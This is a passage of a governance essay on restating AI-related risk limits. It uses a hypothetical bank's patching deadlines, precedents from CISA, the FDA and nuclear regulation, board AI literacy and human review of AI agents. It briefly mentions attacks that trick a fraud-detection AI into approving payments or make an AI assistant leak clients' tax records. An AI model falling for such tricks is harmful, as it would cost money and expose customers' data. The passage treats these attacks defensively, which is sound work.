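Suppose the hypothetical bank has grown and, again using invented numbers, its staff now have 200 critical flaws to fix each year. The board's limit counts every flaw that attackers exploit, whether or not serious harm follows. Each day a flaw stays open, there is a 0.0001 chance that someone exploits it. If every fix takes the full 14 days, the bank should expect 200 × 0.0001 × 14 = 0.28 exploited flaws a year, or about one every three and a half years, which the board has accepted.

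Better AI then raises the daily chance tenfold, to 0.001. With the same deadline, the bank should expect about 2.8 exploited flaws a year. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 24% to 94%.

| What the board does | Calculation | Exploited flaws a year | Accepted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 14 days and openly accepts the result | 200 × 0.001 × 14 | 2.8 | Ten times higher |
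| Cuts the deadline to 1.4 days | 200 × 0.001 × 1.4 | 0.28 | Unchanged |
| Takes systems with 180 of the flaws off the internet, and cuts the deadline to 7 days | (20 × 0.001 + 180 × 0.0001) × 7 | 0.27 | Unchanged |
| Cuts the deadline to 5 days | 200 × 0.001 × 5 | 1.0 | Almost four times higher |

The calculation for taking systems off the internet assumes that the daily chance of an attacker exploiting their flaws returns to its old level. The flaws still carry some risk, because an intruder who gets in another way can use them.

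Few organizations could patch everything in 1.4 days. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be using. CyberScoop reports that the organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organization had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. A bank with a good security team should beat the 43-day median, but 1.4 days is about 30 times faster. If the board set that deadline and staff couldn't meet it, the bank would always be in breach.

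Even instant patching would not prevent every case. SecurityBuzz's *How AI Is Collapsing the Federal Patching Window* cites data from the security company VulnCheck showing that about 29% of the flaws that became known as exploited in 2025 had signs of exploitation on or before the day they became public. If the same share of the bank's 2.8 cases a year came before a fix existed, about 0.8 a year would remain however fast staff worked. The bank would also have to reduce its exposure.

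### Recording which one happened

The five-day deadline is the easiest to misread. The bank has cut its deadline by almost two-thirds and will probably describe this as a stricter policy, but in the same vote its directors accepted almost four times as many exploited flaws.

To separate re-derivation from a decision to accept more risk, the bank can first calculate the limit that would keep the old outcome under the new facts. Here that limit is 1.4 days. Lowering the limit from 14 days to 1.4 is re-derivation, and raising it from 1.4 to five is a decision to accept more risk. The record should show both changes, with the expected number of exploited flaws beside each.

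Without such a record, the board will forget at the next review that it accepted 1.0 as a compromise, treat 1.0 as the normal level, and compromise again from there. Three restatements that each accept 40% more risk leave the bank with 2.7 times the original amount, even though no single increase looked large. The record should therefore include both the original outcome and the latest one.

American nuclear regulation has a similar rule. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), sets out when a plant's operator may change equipment or procedures without amending the plant's license. Among other things, the change must not increase the likelihood or harm of a known kind of accident more than minimally, or make a new kind possible. The operator must write down why each change met the test.

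The operator also generally needs approval to replace the method it uses to show that the plant is safe. It may adjust part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Under a rule like this, JPMorgan's traders would have needed senior approval to adopt a risk model that halved their measured risk. But "minimal" increases in risk could add up, because the operator compares each change with a description of the plant that already includes earlier changes. A bank should compare each change with the last outcome its board approved.

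A patching policy that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in June 2026 is a harder case because it tightened some deadlines and loosened others. It ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, partly because AI helps attackers find and exploit them, but let agencies postpone less serious fixes. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, while some flaws can wait until a system's next major upgrade. The deadline depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them.

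At one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Varying the deadlines is probably a better use of scarce staff than setting one for every flaw. But CISA (2026) announced the change without estimating the total risk before and after, so it is unclear whether agencies as a whole are now accepting more risk.

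Suppose the bank has taken the systems that contain 180 of its 200 flaws off the internet, and it copies the government's shortest and longest deadlines. It fixes the 20 exposed flaws in three days and the other 180 in 60 days. The exposed flaws then account for an expected 0.06 exploited flaws a year and the others for 1.08. The total of 1.14 is about four times what the board accepted, even though the most urgent deadline fell from 14 days to three. If the bank fixed the less urgent flaws in 12 days instead of 60, the total would be 0.28, about what the board accepted, and the new policy would be a pure re-derivation.

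Arithmetic can't always show whether a restated limit raises the risk. Suppose the bank buys an AI system that spots intruders early and cuts the average cost of an exploited flaw from $1 million to $100,000. The bank could then have 2.8 exploited flaws a year instead of 0.28, and its expected loss would still be $280,000. If the board had accepted a yearly loss, nothing would have changed. But this board accepted a number of exploited flaws, perhaps because customers suffer each time and their losses don't appear in the bank's accounts. Only the directors can say whether they cared about the number of flaws or the bank's loss. Until they do, the bank should treat a change of unit from flaws to dollars as a change in the outcome.

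The board may have approved 14 days only because other banks used 14 days, with an analyst working out the 0.28 afterward. In that case, keeping 0.28 preserves a risk level the board never chose. This is often true the first time an organization restates a limit. The sensible response is to show directors the outcome their old limit implied and ask whether they would have accepted it. They may decide it was too high or needlessly low, and the minutes should record their answer as the board's first decision about the outcome.

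### From restriction to expiry

The bank begins with an interim restriction, because an organization that waits for good evidence before acting stays exposed in the meantime. On the day a trigger fires, the head of security orders staff to fix internet-facing systems within five days and switches off the ones customers rarely use. The order has an end date and names the person who can lift it.

Over the next ten working days, the security team gathers evidence on each number in the calculation. It should report a range for the daily chance of exploitation, since the rise may not have been exactly tenfold. The deadline would need to be 2.8 days for a fivefold rise and 0.7 days for a twentyfold rise. The team also checks whether anyone has already broken in. CISA requires agencies to do this for the worst flaws because, according to its press release, "Applying a patch generally does not evict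 a threat actor".

The next step is re-derivation, which should use the old method with the new numbers. Suppose an analyst notices that staff usually install fixes in six days, not 14, and uses six in the new calculation, which gives 1.2 exploited flaws a year instead of 2.8. Compared with the old 0.28, the risk seems to have risen about fourfold. But the analyst's method would have put the old figure at 0.12, so the true rise is still tenfold. The new method may well be better, and the bank can adopt it if it recalculates the old outcome the same way.

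Someone who doesn't run the patching program, such as an internal auditor or a security chief from another firm, then challenges the result. This works best if the challenger sees the evidence but not the proposed limit and calculates one independently, because people who see a finished number tend to check its arithmetic but not its assumptions. Any remaining disagreement should reach the board in the challenger's own words. Lehman's chief risk officer objected to a higher limit and lost. If the directors had received her objection in writing, they would at least have had to overrule her themselves.

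The board now decides whether to keep the old outcome, which isn't always the right choice. Suppose that patching everything in 1.4 days would cost $3 million a year, that taking systems offline and patching in seven days would cost $1 million, and that each exploited flaw costs the bank $500,000. Accepting 2.8 exploited flaws instead of 0.28 adds about $1.26 million a year in expected losses. Directors could reasonably accept the higher risk if the $3 million program were the only alternative, but they shouldn't when the $1 million option is available.

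A higher average makes a bad year much more likely. With an average of 2.8 exploited flaws a year, the bank has about a 15% chance of five or more in the same year, compared with roughly 1 in 90,000 at an average of 0.28. Directors also need to check that a bad year would not exceed the bank's capacity. If they raise the accepted outcome materially, the FSB expects them to discuss the change with their supervisor.

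Finally, the bank records what it assumed and when its approval runs out.

| Entry | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Accepted outcome | 0.28 exploited flaws a year, unchanged |
| Old limit | 14 days |
| New limit | 7 days, with the systems containing 180 of the flaws off the internet |
| Kind of change | Re-derivation, with a temporary increase in risk for three months |
| Assumptions | 200 flaws a year; a daily chance of 0.001 for exposed flaws and 0.0001 for the others |
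| Disagreement | The auditor thinks 0.0001 should be 0.0002, which would give 0.39 exploited flaws a year |
| Expiry | Six months after approval, or sooner if a trigger fires |

The bank's directors can easily overlook the temporary increase in risk, but they have accepted it even if they never discussed it. If moving the systems off the internet takes three months, and staff meanwhile fix every flaw within five days, the bank should expect 0.25 exploited flaws in those months, nearly a full year's allowance.

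An expiry date needs a consequence, or managers will let it pass. When an AI agent's permission to pay refunds expires, a person can approve every payment until the board renews the permission. The bank can't suspend patching in the same way, but it could rule that no new system may go on the internet until the board renews the patching deadline.

### Executives tighten, the board loosens

The procedure takes several weeks, so somebody has to be able to act before it ends. A sensible arrangement is to let executives tighten a limit at once but let only the board loosen it. At 2.8 exploited flaws a year, the bank can expect 0.23 for each month it waits, so if its board meets quarterly, it could use up more than two years' allowance between meetings. If an executive tightens the limit by mistake, the board can usually undo it at the next meeting. Loosening is left to the board because executives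 have more to gain from a looser limit, since their bonuses may depend on the business it allows.

U.S. drug companies work under a rule like this. The Food and Drug Administration's *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) confirms that a company may add or strengthen a warning on a drug's label before the agency approves the change. The agency allows changes without prior approval only in narrow circumstances.

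The FDA also limited companies' power to add warnings. A company needs new information and reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, though it doesn't need proof. The agency wanted to prevent "overwarning", which can put patients off a drug they need or distract them from a more important danger. Critics replied that companies might use the evidence requirement as an excuse to delay warnings. They asked for a lower standard for voluntary warnings, but the FDA refused.

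An organization can settle much of that dispute by requiring more evidence for AI limits that last longer. A warning label may stay in place for years, so it should require decent evidence. An executive who suspends an AI agent for ten days can act on much less, but should need more to extend the suspension.

The FSB's principles are less strict about who may loosen a limit. Under them, chief executives and risk officers should act promptly on exposures near or above a limit, but senior managers may approve some increases in a business line's limit. That can work at a bank whose managers reliably distinguish re-deriving a limit from accepting more risk. Given how Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank handled their calculations, a board has good reason to approve any loosening itself, or at least to approve in advance the formula that permits it.

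### When caution costs too much

Limits drift toward excess caution when an executive can tighten one in an afternoon but loosening it takes a written proposal, a meeting and directors willing to take responsibility. People are also much more likely to remember who loosened a limit before something went wrong than who kept an unnecessary one.

Keeping a useful AI system suspended after its fault is fixed can be expensive. Suppose a bank has a system that stops $60,000 of fraud a week, and a tester finds a way to trick it into approving payments. Executives expect the trick to cost $100,000 a week, so they suspend the system, for an expected net saving of $40,000 a week. Two weeks later the supplier fixes the fault. If only the full board can lift the suspension and it doesn't meet for another eight weeks, the bank loses $480,000 to fraud the system could have stopped.

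A bank that bans an AI tool because it sometimes leaks information may lose its fastest way to find software flaws. The executives should therefore be allowed to impose a restriction only if it keeps every other risk within its limit, and whoever imposes it should have to estimate what the organization would lose as a result.

A board can reduce the problem in two ways without giving up control. It can appoint two or three directors who may lift an interim restriction within a few days, after hearing from the independent challenger. It can also agree in advance to loosen a limit when the evidence improves. For example, the bank's refund clause gives a higher cap to a system that passes a harder test. Because the directors have already accepted the looser limit, managers only check that a system meets the conditions.

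The case for caution is much stronger where a mistake would be irreversible. A wrongful refund costs the bank up to $200, and the bank can tighten the cap again the next day. A frontier developer that releases a dangerous model's weights can't take them back, so it should demand far better evidence before loosening the relevant limit, even if waiting is expensive.

### Whether directors know enough

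Many of the directors who would make these decisions know little about AI. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports that 66% of respondents to a Deloitte survey said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of it, down from 79% in the previous survey. The share who said AI was not on the board's agenda fell from 45% to 31%.

Other counts look worse. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites research that found just 13% of S&P 500 boards had anyone with AI expertise, and a National Association of Corporate Directors finding that 17% have a plan to educate directors about AI. Business Chief (2026) cites figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, showing that 83% of S&P 500 boards had named AI a material risk but only 2.7% of their directors had disclosed any expertise in it.

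Counts based on disclosure probably understate what boards do, because a company can discuss AI without telling investors. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 8% of 3,048 American companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI, while in NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss it. But setting aside time to discuss AI doesn't mean a board is able to question an estimate.

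In BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), 75% of directors thought they knew at least as much about AI as their peers, but most of those peers may know little. Nearly 40% of chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy, though chief executives aren't neutral judges of the people who supervise them.

Axios also cites an MIT study in which companies with AI-literate boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers'. That may be because successful companies can recruit such directors more easily, and a high return is weak evidence that a board sets good limits.

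A director can question the patching deadline without knowing how a language model works. The calculation multiplies three numbers, and a director can ask where each came from, who disagreed, and what deadline would keep the outcome unchanged. International Banker's *Approving AI Is the Easy Part. Can Financial-Services Boards Challenge It?* (2026), by three partners at the accounting firm Grant Thornton UK, similarly argues that directors should know which decisions an AI system influences, how much it can do alone, and what would make a person step in. If the system belongs to a supplier, they should also know how the supplier makes and announces changes.

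Some choices that look technical belong to directors, and Petro argues in *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews* that AI accuracy in health care is one of them. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. At one setting, the system misses ten cancers and sends 500 healthy people for more tests. At another, it misses two but sends 2,000 healthy people. An engineer can measure this tradeoff, but directors should decide whether finding eight more cancers is worth 1,500 more needless tests, because the answer depends on what the hospital will accept.

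Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have doubts about requiring a person to approve whatever an AI system does, and consider overall accountability more important. Boards with little expertise may be tempted to require such approval.

The refund agent shows two of the difficulties with human approval. If the bank handles 100,000 refunds a year and each check takes four minutes, manual approval takes about 27 hours of work every working day, and a bank that has cut its customer-service staff may not have enough people. Reviewers also have little reason to keep looking closely when mistakes are rare. A reviewer who checks 100 refunds a day will come across about two mistakes a day if 1 in 50 is wrong, but only about one a week if 1 in 500 is. Human approval is useful as an interim restriction,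 but as a permanent safeguard it needs its own test, for instance slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### Without a risk department

A firm of ten accountants can't run this procedure and doesn't have to. The FSB lets smaller financial firms apply its principles in proportion to their size and complexity, and the same approach suits small firms in any trade. One page is enough to list what the firm must not lose, what it assumes about attackers and its own AI tools, what it would switch off first, and when the owner will review the page.

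The firm can adopt limits from existing schemes. Cyber Essentials, the British certificate, sets a 14-day deadline for installing serious updates. IASME now also fails any applicant that does not use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) on every cloud service that offers it. Faster attackers can make these limits outdated too, so the owner should treat 14 days as the maximum and turn on automatic updates wherever possible. CISA also offers its newer scheme for organizations of any kind to use.

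A small firm can usually reduce its exposure more easily than it can patch faster. For example, an accountant who closes an unused remote login no longer has to patch it. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* lists limiting the number of systems and services exposed online among five urgent steps for businesses.

The owner is both the executive and the board, so nobody else can stop a bad decision to loosen a limit. As a simple substitute for that check, she can tighten a limit alone but wait a week and ask one outsider before loosening one. The owner of a similar business is often a better choice than the firm's IT supplier, who may have something to sell. For example, if the firm's AI assistant can read clients' tax records and the owner hears of a trick that makes such assistants leak data, she can disconnect it that afternoon. Before she reconnects it,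 she should write down whether the supplier has fixed the fault or she has decided to accept the risk.
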